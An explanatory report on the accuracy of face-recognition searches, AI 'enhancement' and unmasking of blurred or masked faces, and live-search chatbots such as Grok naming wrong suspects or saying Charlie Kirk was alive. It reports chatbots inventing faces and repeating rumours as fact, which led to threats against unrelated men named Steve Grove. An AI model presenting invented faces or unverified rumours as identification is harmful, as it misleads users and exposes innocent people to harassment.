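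A false match rate that is low enough for unlocking a phone can be far too high for searching a large gallery of faces. Apple claims a rate of about 1 in 1 million for Face ID, which works well for unlocking a phone because the software only has to compare a stranger's face with the owner's. At the same rate, each search of a gallery of 10 million strangers would produce about ten false matches.

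Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people and the false match rate is 1 in 10 million. Each search returns one wrong person on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Suppose also that the right person is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds him in 90% of those cases. In 100 searches, the software returns the right person 45 times, along with about 100 wrong people. So only 45 of the 145 people returned, or 31%, are the right person.

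These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the false match rate:

| False match rate | Wrong people returned in 100 searches | Chance that a search returns at least one wrong person | Share of people returned who are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 9.5% | 82% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1% | 98% |

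The table makes strict thresholds look slightly too good, because it assumes the software finds 90% of the right people in every row. In practice, a stricter threshold would miss more of them.

The share of right answers also depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery. If the person is there in 10% of searches instead of half, the share in the 1 in 10 million case falls from 31% to about 8%. In a manhunt, how often the person is in the gallery is the hardest number to know. The Brown gunman lived in Miami, so a gallery of people from Rhode Island might well have left him out.

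The formula for at least one false match is approximate because it treats comparisons as independent and equally likely to go wrong. Twins and siblings resemble each other, and a suspect with a common type of face may match several strangers while another matches none. This clustering leaves the average number of false matches at N × f, but it usually makes the chance of at least one smaller than the formula suggests, because the errors are concentrated in fewer searches. Some search software doesn't compare the photograph with each face separately. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out that the formula does not apply to such software, which researchers have to test on whole searches.

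### Results with good photographs

NIST tests one-to-many search, its term for comparing one photograph with a whole gallery, in two ways. It searches for people who are in the gallery and counts how often the software misses them. It also searches for people who aren't in the gallery and counts how often the software returns anyone above the threshold.

The best algorithms make very few errors in NIST's tests. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07%, or 7 errors in 10,000 searches, in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all of NIST's mugshot categories, including the 12-million gallery, and had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025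 entry. NIST ran the tests, but this account of the results comes from the vendor.

A low miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also low, because software that matched everybody would never miss a suspect. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives both rates for an earlier NEC result. The software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found when it was set so that 1 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a match.

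If software achieved that false alarm rate in a gallery of 12 million people, its false match rate would be about 1 in 12 billion, far better than any row in the table above. Almost everyone it returned would be the right person, provided that the suspects were in the gallery reasonably often. So the 31% figure shows what can happen when a search lacks the best software, a strict threshold or a good photograph. It is not a forecast for searches that have all three.

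### Results with poor photographs

A mugshot is close to ideal for face recognition. The person faces the camera in good light, and someone can retake a bad picture. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed the low error rates of the time mostly to excellent mugshots of cooperative people, and found that errors rose with webcam pictures and photographs taken "in the wild". Pictures from a manhunt tend to be "in the wild" photographs.

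Grother says that a face search "will succeed 100% of the time" under five conditions:

- The software is recent and among the best.
- The gallery includes the person.
- The gallery photograph isn't too old.
- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has only limited quality problems.

Even then, he adds caveats about twins, covered faces and differences between demographic groups. In a manhunt, the user often can't check whether the second condition is met and can see that the last one isn't.

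Still, the range of usable photographs has grown a lot. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then had ten algorithms search it using earlier and later pictures of him. The portrait came first with a high score even when the search picture showed him in shadow or from the side. Some other pictures were still too hard. With one, the portrait didn't make the top 50, and with another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. The demonstration involved only one man, who knew he was in the gallery. But side views used to be much harder. In 2020 the top-ranked software for them missed 39% of people at a strict threshold, according to its maker, Paravision, in *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*.

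Old gallery photographs are a particular problem with young suspects. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when their gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. A search may miss a young suspect if the gallery has only an old school photograph of him, even if the picture that police release is sharp.

A search using a poor picture can also find the right person without showing that the match is correct. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that with at least 5% of images, the correct person often came first in the list, but with a score too weak to separate a true match from a false one. Someone who already knew the answer would call this a success, but someone trying to identify an unknown suspect would have no good reason to believe the top result.

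A bad photograph can make software match the wrong person, as well as miss the right one. In an example from Grother, a face only 32 pixels wide and 24 high got a high score against a picture of somebody else. His results also show that the false match rate rises as the head turns away from the camera. A search with a blurred still may therefore have a much higher false match rate than the one measured on mugshots at the same threshold. Searching with an AI-generated face adds another source of error, because the software then compares features that may not be the suspect's.

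### Some groups get more false matches

False match rates also vary with people's sex, age and ancestry, even in high-quality photographs. One possible cause is that the developer trained the software on too few faces from a group, which makes it worse at telling members of that group apart.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as often. NIST ran these searches against a gallery of border-crossing photographs and used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

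NIST warns that the ratios partly reflect who was in the gallery. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more people to be confused with. If false matches come mainly from a person's own group, this difference would make errors only about 3.4 times as common, which leaves a factor of about 60 unexplained. The gallery contained only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises their ratio to East European women, to about 50. These rough estimates suggest that the software itself was much worse at distinguishing the women in these two groups.

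NIST (2019) found that some one-to-many algorithms did not have large demographic differences in false positives, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Buying better software is therefore a partial remedy, but someone using a search service needs to know which algorithm it runs.

A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, because the person in the picture is unknown. If the operator chose that threshold using a group with few false matches, it could be far too loose for another group. After the Boston bombing and the Brown shooting, users accused several people partly because of their apparent ethnicity. Even without that prejudice, a face search could add to the problem by returning more wrong people from the same groups.

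### The Boston suspects' photographs

The FBI published poor photographs of two suspects in the Boston Marathon bombings and later identified them, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test face recognition. The technology had failed to identify the two men, the Tsarnaev brothers, during the manhunt. A month later, Klontz and Jain tried to find them with three commercial systems (*A Case Study on Unconstrained Facial Recognition Using the Boston Marathon Bombings*, 2013).

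The researchers cropped five faces from the FBI's images, two of Tamerlan Tsarnaev and three of his brother Dzhokhar. They searched for each face in a gallery of one million mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida, plus three known pictures of each brother, and recorded where those known pictures ranked in each list of results.

| System | Best rank for Tamerlan | Best rank for Dzhokhar |
| --- | --- | --- |
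| NeoFace 3.1 | 12,446 | 1 |
| PittPatt 5.2.2 | Could not process his pictures | 139 |
| FaceVACS 8.6 | 527,252 | 51,143 |

Only one of the 13 searches ranked the right person first. That search, which found Dzhokhar, is the one people remember, and its result is impressive for 2013. In the other 12, the top result was a stranger from the Florida mugshots, so anyone who accused the top match would have accused the wrong person.

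NeoFace was a good system for its time. In a 2010 NIST test, it ranked the right person first in 92% of searches through 1.6 million booking photographs. Tamerlan's sunglasses and the quality of the images seem to explain most of the difference. Grother's demonstrations suggest that current software would do much better. In an earlier round, algorithms from about 2023 found Tamerlan from a picture in which he wore sunglasses.

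Klontz and Jain then restricted the gallery to white men of roughly the right age. NeoFace's best rank for Tamerlan improved to 1,746, but out of 174,718 faces instead of a million. He moved only from the top 1.2% to the top 1%, so the filter mostly shortened the list without making the software much better at recognising him. An amateur who guessed his age or ethnicity wrongly would also have filtered him out.

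Searching with more photographs didn't always help. When the researchers combined Dzhokhar's best photograph with another, the correct picture dropped from first to third. One of the five photographs seemed to be an "enhanced" version of another. It did worse than the apparent original in seven of nine comparisons. In one of them, the correct picture ranked 14,965th with the original and 997,871st, almost last, with the enhanced version.

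The successful match was with a graduation photograph from Facebook, in which Dzhokhar's head was at a similar angle. The researchers took this as a reason to search several kinds of database. That seems right, but they already knew who the brothers were when they chose these pictures. The experiment tested whether software could find the men in a gallery that contained them, but not whether anyone could have recognised, on the night of 18 April, that the first face was right on one list and wrong on the others.

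### What a "93% match" means

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon sued. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, sets out his allegations in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

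According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, apparently with these photographs or others of similar quality. The investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, and the same words appeared in the arrest warrant application. Both police agencies declined to comment to CBS News for its report, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

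A similarity score measures how close two lists of numbers are, though most people would probably read this one as a 93% chance that the man was Dillon. NIST states that scores cannot be understood as probabilities of a match, and that developers choose their own scales. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000.

A face-match score is meaningful only to someone who knows how often pairs of different people score as high. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people would score as high on those algorithms. A 2014 algorithm gave the same pair 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118 but was a failed match.

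Even that isn't enough to give a probability of identity, because the size of the gallery matters too. Suppose that on some system 90% of true matches score 93 or more, only 1 in 10 million strangers do, and there is a 50% chance that the right person is in the gallery. In a gallery of 100 people, almost everyone who scored 93 or more would be the right person. In a gallery of 40 million, about four strangers would reach 93 in each search, so only about 10% of the people returned would be right.

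Forty million is a realistic database size for Florida. CBS News reports that police used a system called FACESNXT. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* says this system lets them search about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs. The complaint mentions only "an FRT database" when it describes the search, so it is not quite certain that police used FACESNXT. Some people also have several photographs in the system, so it would contain fewer different faces than photographs.

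Police had other evidence that should have lowered their confidence. The restaurant's manager said the man was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived hundreds of miles away. Number-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that day. Dillon told the officer on the phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, a detail that could have ruled him out. According to the complaint, the warrant application left all of this out.

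Instead, police showed the manager six photographs, and she was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. Her identification added little to the evidence from the face search. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and police then chose the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon. So he was likely to be the closest match to the manager's memory whether or not he was guilty. According to the complaint, witnesses picked the wrong person in such line-ups in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face searches.

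The same thing can happen online without a line-up. If one user posts a face search result next to a police picture and 500 others reply that it looks just like him, their replies mostly confirm that the software found a similar face, which is what it is designed to do.

We can't work out how often police searches go wrong from fifteen known cases. We would also need to know how many searches police ran, how many led to correct arrests and how many mistakes never became public. Dillon's case shows that a formal rule may not be enough to prevent mistakes, since the Jacksonville Beach police department's policy already described face search results as "strictly investigative leads".

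### Face search services open to the public

Amateurs were trying to identify suspects with face recognition long before the Brown shooting. Klontz and Jain note that after the 2011 London riots, some used the Face.com service to look for people in published pictures, with little success. Grother lists PimEyes, Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai as current examples of face search sites.

Such sites let members of the public search for a face, which used to require access to a police database. They compare the photo with images from the web. The result may be a link to a page rather than a name, so the user still has to decide whether the face is the same and whether the page identifies the person correctly, and could be wrong about either.

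The advantage of a web gallery is that it can include people whom police have never photographed, and the one good result in the Boston experiment came from a Facebook picture. But web pictures are less consistent than mugshots, and a person who keeps off social media may be missing from the gallery. In that case, a search without a strict threshold will return somebody else, perhaps only because that person has posted more pictures.

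NIST's results don't measure how accurate these sites are. NIST tests algorithms on its own galleries, but a site's accuracy also depends on which pictures it has collected and how closely a face must match before the site shows it. Even if a site used one of the top-ranked algorithms, the 0.07% error rate for mugshots would not apply to a blurred still from a doorbell camera.

To estimate how often a result is right, a user would need to know the size of the gallery, how often strangers score above the site's threshold with pictures of similar quality, and roughly how likely the suspect is to be in the gallery. A general claim to be "accurate" doesn't provide any of these, and neither does a percentage beside a face. The likelihood that the suspect is in the gallery would be uncertain even if the company published everything it knew, because nobody knows whether an unidentified person has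 pictures online.

A correct match can also lead police to an innocent person if someone else has used that person's photographs online. In May 2025 a man in Florida sent two photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl on a dating app. According to The Florida Trib, officers used face recognition to identify the man in the pictures as Nick, a supermarket assistant manager whose full name the outlet withheld. The match was correct, but the sender had taken Nick's photographs from the internet to impersonate him. Police arrested Nick at work in front of customers and colleagues.

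## What does AI enhancement add to a blurred or masked face?

A face search needs a usable photograph, but the pictures police release after an attack often show a blurred or masked face. Chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT can turn such a picture into a sharp portrait within seconds. The added detail comes from what the software has learned about other people's faces, so the portrait is at best a good guess at what the suspect looks like.

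### 256 values for 16,384 pixels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue. A face 16 pixels wide and 16 high therefore has 256 values for each colour. To enlarge it to 128 × 128, software has to supply 16,384 values for each colour.

Each pixel in the small picture is roughly the average of a block of 64 pixels in the large one. If the average is 120, all 64 pixels could be 120, or half could be 60 and half 180. The dark half might be a scar, the edge of a nostril or a shadow, and the small picture would look the same in every case. Each color channel therefore gives 256 equations for 16,384 unknowns, which leaves 16,128 values undetermined.

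Most ways of filling in the missing pixel values would look like static. Software that has learned what faces look like can rule these out, but many possible faces remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows portraits of visibly different people that all shrink to the same blurred image.

A masked face is harder to enhance than a blurred one because the picture has no brightness values for the mouth and chin, while a blurred picture still has the average brightness of each part of the face.

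### How software chooses a face

PULSE, which researchers at Duke University developed, is old by the standards of image software, but its method is easy to follow.

1. A generator, which is a neural network trained on photographs of faces, turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face.
2. The software shrinks this face and measures how much it differs from the blurred picture.
3. It adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, then tries again. A hundred rounds take about five seconds.
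4. If the final face is close enough to the blurred picture when shrunk, the software returns it.

The software produces a different face when it starts from different random numbers. Many faces would pass the test in step 4, including the suspect's, and the software cannot determine which one is real.

The results look convincing. Forty people rated pictures enlarged from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 on a scale from 1 to 5. PULSE's faces averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs, while a standard enlargement without AI averaged 1.34. At 1,024 × 1,024, PULSE's faces scored better than real ones on an automatic measure of naturalness. Neither test measured whether the face belonged to the right person.

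The generator's training also affects which face it produces. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces from their generator were white and 10.1% were Black. If a blurred picture leaves a suspect's race unclear, such a system is more likely to return a white face, which could lead people to search for someone of the wrong race.

Software designed to return the most accurate picture, rather than the most realistic one, produces a blur, because accuracy is usually measured by squared error. Suppose one pixel near the mouth is equally likely to be 0 or 100. If the software chooses 50, its squared error is always 2,500. If it chooses 0 or 100, the error is zero half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. The lowest average error therefore comes from a grey that the real face certainly doesn't have, and choosing this way across the whole face smooths away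 the detail.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove a general version of this. They consider every possible restoration method whose average error is no more than D, and ask how closely its pictures could resemble real photographs as a group:

P(D) = the smallest possible gap between restored pictures and real photographs, given an average error of at most D

Allowing more error permits more methods, so P(D) can only fall or stay level as D rises. The proof also shows that a method with the lowest possible error generally does not produce natural-looking pictures, whichever measure of error is used. Software well short of the theoretical limit can still become both more accurate and more realistic, so newer tools may be more accurate than PULSE. Once software reaches that limit, it can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate.

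The same trade-off applies to compression, which also discards detail, and security footage has often been compressed before anyone tries to enhance it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended the classic theory of how much error a given level of compression causes to include how realistic the result looks.

A chatbot user can see whether a picture looks realistic, but would need to know the suspect's real face to judge whether it is accurate.

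### What extra frames can add

Combining several video frames can recover real detail. Suppose a camera records a face at 16 × 16 pixels in 64 frames, and the face shifts by a different fraction of a pixel each time. Each frame then averages slightly different patches of the face, so together the frames give 64 × 256 = 16,384 equations. In principle, that is enough to solve for the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image. In practice, noise, compression, changes of expression and misaligned frames make the result worse.

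If neither the face nor the camera moves, each frame repeats the same 256 equations, so averaging the frames reduces noise but can't reveal finer detail. More frames also can't show a chin that a mask covers throughout the video.

### The altered pictures of Charlie Kirk's killer

On 11 September 2025, the day after Kirk's death, the FBI published pictures from a stairwell camera at the university. The German broadcaster DW's fact check *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) counts six images the FBI released before the arrest. Only one showed the person's face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

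X users asked Grok to improve pictures of a man, and PolitiFact found that Grok had created images of a different person. Grok replaced a US flag on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes. In response to one request for better quality, it produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela.

People could check the AI-enhanced pictures by looking at the clothes, which were fairly clear in the originals. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* points out an added wristwatch and black shoelaces that should have been white. Nobody could check the face in the same detail, but software that got visible shoelaces wrong probably did no better with the hidden parts of the face.

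The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of Grok's versions and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". More than 1,000 people shared it. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but refused to take it down and told a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. The office could have taken the picture out of circulation and still kept a record of what it had published, which an agency may have good reason to do.

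Some altered pictures also carried FOX 13's watermark, presumably because someone had given the software a genuine picture from the station. Viewers could easily have thought a newsroom had checked them.

Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 that people might hesitate to report someone they suspected if that person didn't look like a widely shared AI picture. This effect would be hard to measure, since police can't count calls people never made. He also rejected the idea that such pictures are like police sketches. A sketch usually draws on a witness's memory of the person, and few people would mistake it for a photograph.

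The people who doubted that police had arrested the right man were comparing Tyler Robinson's mugshot with pictures like these. One TikTok user pointed to different mouths, chins and noses. The faces did differ, but the user wrongly believed that the altered picture came from the FBI.

ChatGPT had the same problem as Grok. When DW's fact-checkers gave it the FBI's picture as a demonstration, it returned an image that was sharper and more detailed than the original.

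### Unmasking the agent in Minneapolis

After an immigration agent shot Renee Good on 7 January 2026, the public had video of him, but a mask hid the lower half of his face. One X user told Grok to "remove this person's face mask", and it produced a highly realistic face. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, found several such images on social media, all made by Grok from screenshots of the masked man.

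A post with the AI images and the words "We need his name" drew more than 1.3 million views, according to *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The man who posted it, who runs a political action committee opposed to Donald Trump, later claimed to have deleted it after learning that the images were AI-generated, but users could still see it. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, counted 4.24 million views for four AI-generated falsehoods about the shooting, a total that does not separate out views of the unmasked face.

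Thompson (2026), in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, reproduces a Facebook post that showed the invented face, named the agent as Steve Grove, and gave readers a phone number so they could demand his prosecution.

Steven Grove, the gun-shop owner in Missouri, said he had never been to Minnesota. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. People threatened him and his family.

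Steve Grove, publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, received thousands of hostile posts, including one urging people to find "his address and whole history". *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that users also accused the newspaper of covering up the truth, even after reliable outlets had named the real agent. Some called for a boycott.

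Reporters identified the agent without using his face. Fortune's *ICE shooter in Minneapolis identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains how.

1. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said a fleeing driver had dragged the same officer with a car the previous June.
2. A spokesperson for her department confirmed that she meant an incident in Bloomington, Minnesota.
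3. Court records from the Bloomington case named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross.

This would have led to the wrong man if Noem had confused two officers. But Vice President JD Vance separately described the earlier incident, and Tuquero found that his details matched the court filing. Other people could check each step, but they couldn't check Grok's guess at the shape of a chin. The Star Tribune, among other outlets, published Ross's name the day after the shooting.

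The original video could still help rule people out. Users also circulated a picture of a man with a Nazi tattoo behind his ear and said he was the agent. FOX 21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press fact check, reports that the footage showed the agent had no such tattoo and that his earlobe was a different shape.

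Enhancement can confuse people about what happened as well as who was there. Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and thousands of people shared an AI-enhanced still of the moment. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that one agent in it had no head or hands, and that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. Officials disagreed about whether Pretti had brandished a gun, so a picture that altered hands and guns was especially misleading.

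### Does an enhanced face match the right person?

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, tested AI unmasking on people whose real faces they knew. They took photographs of 400 people, removed everything below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to restore the face. They used Grok for 80 of the people. Face-recognition software then compared each result with the original on a scale from −1 to 1.

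| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| A face restored by Gemini and the original | 0.52 |
| A face restored by Grok and the original | 0.51 |
| A face restored by ChatGPT and the original | 0.34 |
| Photographs of two different people of the same sex and race | 0.04 |

The restored faces were much closer to the right person than a stranger's face would be, probably because the software could work from the real eyes and forehead. But they were clearly worse than a second photograph of that person, even though the researchers compared each restored face with the same photograph it was made from, which made matching easier because the lighting and head angle were the same.

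Their second test was closer to real life. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to remove the masks from pictures of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The averages were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. The software may have seen many photographs of these senators during training, so it could do worse with an unknown person.

The result also varies between attempts. When the researchers had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. With a threshold between those scores, the software would recognise the senator in some pictures but not others.

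Cooper and Farid didn't test whether searching with the masked photograph itself would work better, though some face-recognition software can compare masked faces directly with a gallery. Their experiment therefore shows that faces unmasked by AI match unreliably, but not how much of the problem comes from the mask and how much from the unmasking.

The evidence is mixed for faces that are merely turned away or unclear. *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (Norman and Farid, 2024) found that making a face look better does not reliably make it easier for software to recognise. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) then tested face-recognition software on line-ups of six pictures, one of the right person and five of close lookalikes.

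The better of two recognition programs picked the right person from a line-up 89.5% of the time. After AI turned the faces in the line-up towards the camera and sharpened them, the program's accuracy fell to 77.8%. With another method, which built a 3D model of each face, it fell to 43.4%. Turning and sharpening the faces corrected about a third of the program's original errors but caused a larger number of new ones.

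Accuracy rose to 92.8% when the researchers used enhancement only on the line-ups that a separate program predicted would fail. So enhancement can help if there is a reliable way to tell when to use it, but someone with one blurred picture and a chatbot doesn't have one.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports a much larger gain from enhancement, 55.4 percentage points in accuracy on pictures with damage such as motion blur or repeated compression. The software must therefore have been right less than 45% of the time before enhancement. Norman and Farid's program was already right 89.5% of the time, so enhancement could raise its accuracy by at most 10.5 points but could lower it by much more.

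These gains are possible even though enhancement can't recover detail that a picture has lost, because it may help software use the detail that remains. Software trained mostly on clear photographs may handle a blurred one badly, even when the blur has left enough detail to tell two people apart. Repairing the blur helps in that case, but enhancement can't do the same for a masked face because the picture contains no detail of the covered area.

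*IQPFR* (2025), which presents a method for restoring damaged pictures of faces, says that no method can preserve a person's identity perfectly and that a restored face can mislead people trying to recognise someone.

None of these experiments tested how well people recognise faces. People may do worse than software with enhanced faces, because they can see that a blurred picture contains little information, and enhancement hides this.

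### What forensic guidance allows

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), written for people who run face searches and check the results, says that enhancing a poor picture may bring the right person into the results. It also gives an example of the opposite. A search with an original security-camera picture returned the right man's mugshot, though with a low score. After software sharpened the picture and changed the apparent shape of his mouth, he no longer appeared in the results. The document warns that strangers may get high scores instead.

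The guidance calls for "extreme caution" with enhancement but does not ban it. Anyone deciding whether a search result could be the right person must compare it with the original picture, not the enhanced one. An investigator could therefore use an enhanced picture to find a lead but not to confirm it. The same rule would help online, where users could compare the person they had found with the original still. If the still is too blurred for a comparison, the enhanced version can't show whether it's the same person either.

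The document is on a government website, but the organisation that reviews US forensic standards does not endorse it. According to NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee*, that organisation endorses only the standards on its registry and its technical guidance documents, and this is a reference document. The rule about using the original has firmer support, because the document says existing forensic standards already require examiners to base their final opinion on the original.

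### Running a face search on an invented face

Someone who gets a sharp face from a chatbot can upload it to a face search site. The results for the unmasked senators suggest how badly such a search could go. In the table below, the middle column shows how often one program failed to match an unmasked senator with the senator's real portrait. The last column is an estimate for a gallery of 10 million other people.

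| False match rate | Unmasked senators missed | Strangers returned per search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 52.3% | 10 |

At the strictest threshold in the table, a search with an AI-unmasked face still returns about ten strangers, and it misses the right person about half the time when he is in the gallery. With two real photographs of the same person, the program missed fewer than 1 in 10,000 matches at that threshold, so an operator could use a much stricter one. With an AI-unmasked face, a stricter threshold would miss the right person even more often.

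A second program did slightly better, missing 44.5% at the strictest threshold. The estimate of how many strangers would match assumes that an invented face matches other people no more often than a real photograph does, which Cooper and Farid didn't measure. The true number could be higher if the software tends to fill in features that many people share.

The top result of any face search will resemble the picture the user uploaded. If that picture is an AI-enhanced face, the user now has two sharp pictures that look alike, which can feel like confirmation. The resemblance would be much less impressive if the user compared the same person with the masked original.

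Repeated attempts add more candidates, because each new unmasking gives a slightly different face, and searching with it can return different people. If every search returns one stranger, ten attempts could produce ten wrong suspects. A user who already suspects someone can keep trying until that person appears.

*IdentiFace* (2026) describes a research system that deliberately generates suspects' faces and searches with them. In simulated tests with sketches, refining the face over several rounds raised one version's match rate from just over half to about three quarters. The researchers also tested the system with seven volunteers, and a trial ended successfully when the search returned the right volunteer. They could recognise a correct match because they already knew whom they were looking for, whereas nobody in a manhunt knows which round, if any, produced the right face.

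Some enhancement tools use a second photograph of the person as a guide. This can preserve identity better, but only if the guide shows the right person. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) stresses this and demonstrates the effect of deliberately supplying somebody else's photograph. In a manhunt, a user might supply a picture of the person they already suspect. Any likeness to the suspect in the result could then come from that picture, so it would not be evidence that the suspicion was correct.

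The name Steve Grove may have entered the Minneapolis case through an invented face. Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, told the publisher that users had probably run an unmasked picture through a reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online, and that the search had wrongly returned his name. Cooper and Farid state this as fact. But the NPR report they cite says the name's origin was not immediately clear, and the Associated Press and Thompson also call it unclear.

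Tuquero observed that the gun-shop owner resembles the AI images. This gives the theory some support, since a search on an invented face would tend to return someone who looked like it. But people could have started with the name instead. They would have found several Steve Groves and might have chosen the one who looked most like the picture. None of these accounts includes the search result.

If DiResta is right, a chatbot generated half a face and a search tool linked it to a real man's name. A comparison with the actual agent could have helped the gun-shop owner, who told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. It would have helped the publisher less, because people were attacking him over his name.

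## Why do chatbots name the wrong suspects and victims in breaking news?

For nearly two days after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, police had not named a suspect. CBS News found at least ten posts in which Grok gave wrong names anyway. Until police identify a suspect, a live-search chatbot may have little except rumours to draw on.

### How a chatbot looks up an answer

A chatbot's language model learned from text its developer collected earlier, often months before, so it contains nothing about an attack that happened an hour ago. The chatbot therefore has to search for information before it writes. Companies publish few details, but the process generally has three steps.

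1. The system turns the question into one or more searches and retrieves posts and web pages that match.
2. It ranks the results and gives the language model a small selection of passages. The ranking may favour passages that closely match the question, or ones that are recent, popular or from well-known outlets.
3. The model writes an answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the question, the passages and the text so far.

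This works well when many reliable pages state the answer, as they do once police have announced a name. But the process doesn't include questioning witnesses. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that these tools base their answers on what is likely and don't check facts. If enough posts question whether someone has died, he said, the answer may reflect that doubt.

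In a similar case, CBS News found a dozen Grok replies that said Kirk himself was alive the day after his death. One reply quoted by Futurism said he "survives this one easily", and another called the video of the shooting a meme with edited effects. Later replies confirmed that he was dead, but by the next morning Grok's replies again said he was alive.

Such reversals make more sense if the chatbot writes each answer separately. Two people who ask the same question a minute apart can get answers based on different passages. A correction in one reply helps the next user only if the search happens to return that reply or the company changes the system.

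### Many copies of one rumour

Many users, and then Grok, repeated the fake Fox account's claim that Michael Mallinson had shot Kirk. Abels and colleagues quote one post that credited Fox News and had more than 992,000 views. By then, a search for the killer's name could have returned the original post, posts that cited "Fox" and posts that copied those. All of them would have named Mallinson, but together they were no better evidence than the original post alone.

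Nobody outside the company knows which posts Grok retrieved, but tweets about the Boston bombing give a rough idea of how easily a small selection of posts can leave out every correction. Suppose a chatbot drew ten tweets at random from the false tweets and corrections about Sunil Tripathi. With about five false tweets for each correction, it would get no corrections about one time in six, and more often on the night his name spread. For the rumour that an eight-year-old girl had died running the marathon, which had 44 false tweets per correction, it would get none 80% of the time.

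Real systems rank posts instead of choosing them at random. A ranking that favours official sources could pick out one police statement from thousands of rumours. But if the system favours posts that closely match the question, it could pick a rumour instead, because a post saying that a particular man shot Kirk fits "who shot Kirk?" better than a post saying that police are still looking.

Favouring established news outlets doesn't fully solve the problem either. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) describe a false claim from June 2025 that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried the story, so a chatbot that relied only on established outlets would have found support for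 it. NewsGuard's researchers checked the flight numbers and contacted a flight-tracking company, which confirmed that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace.

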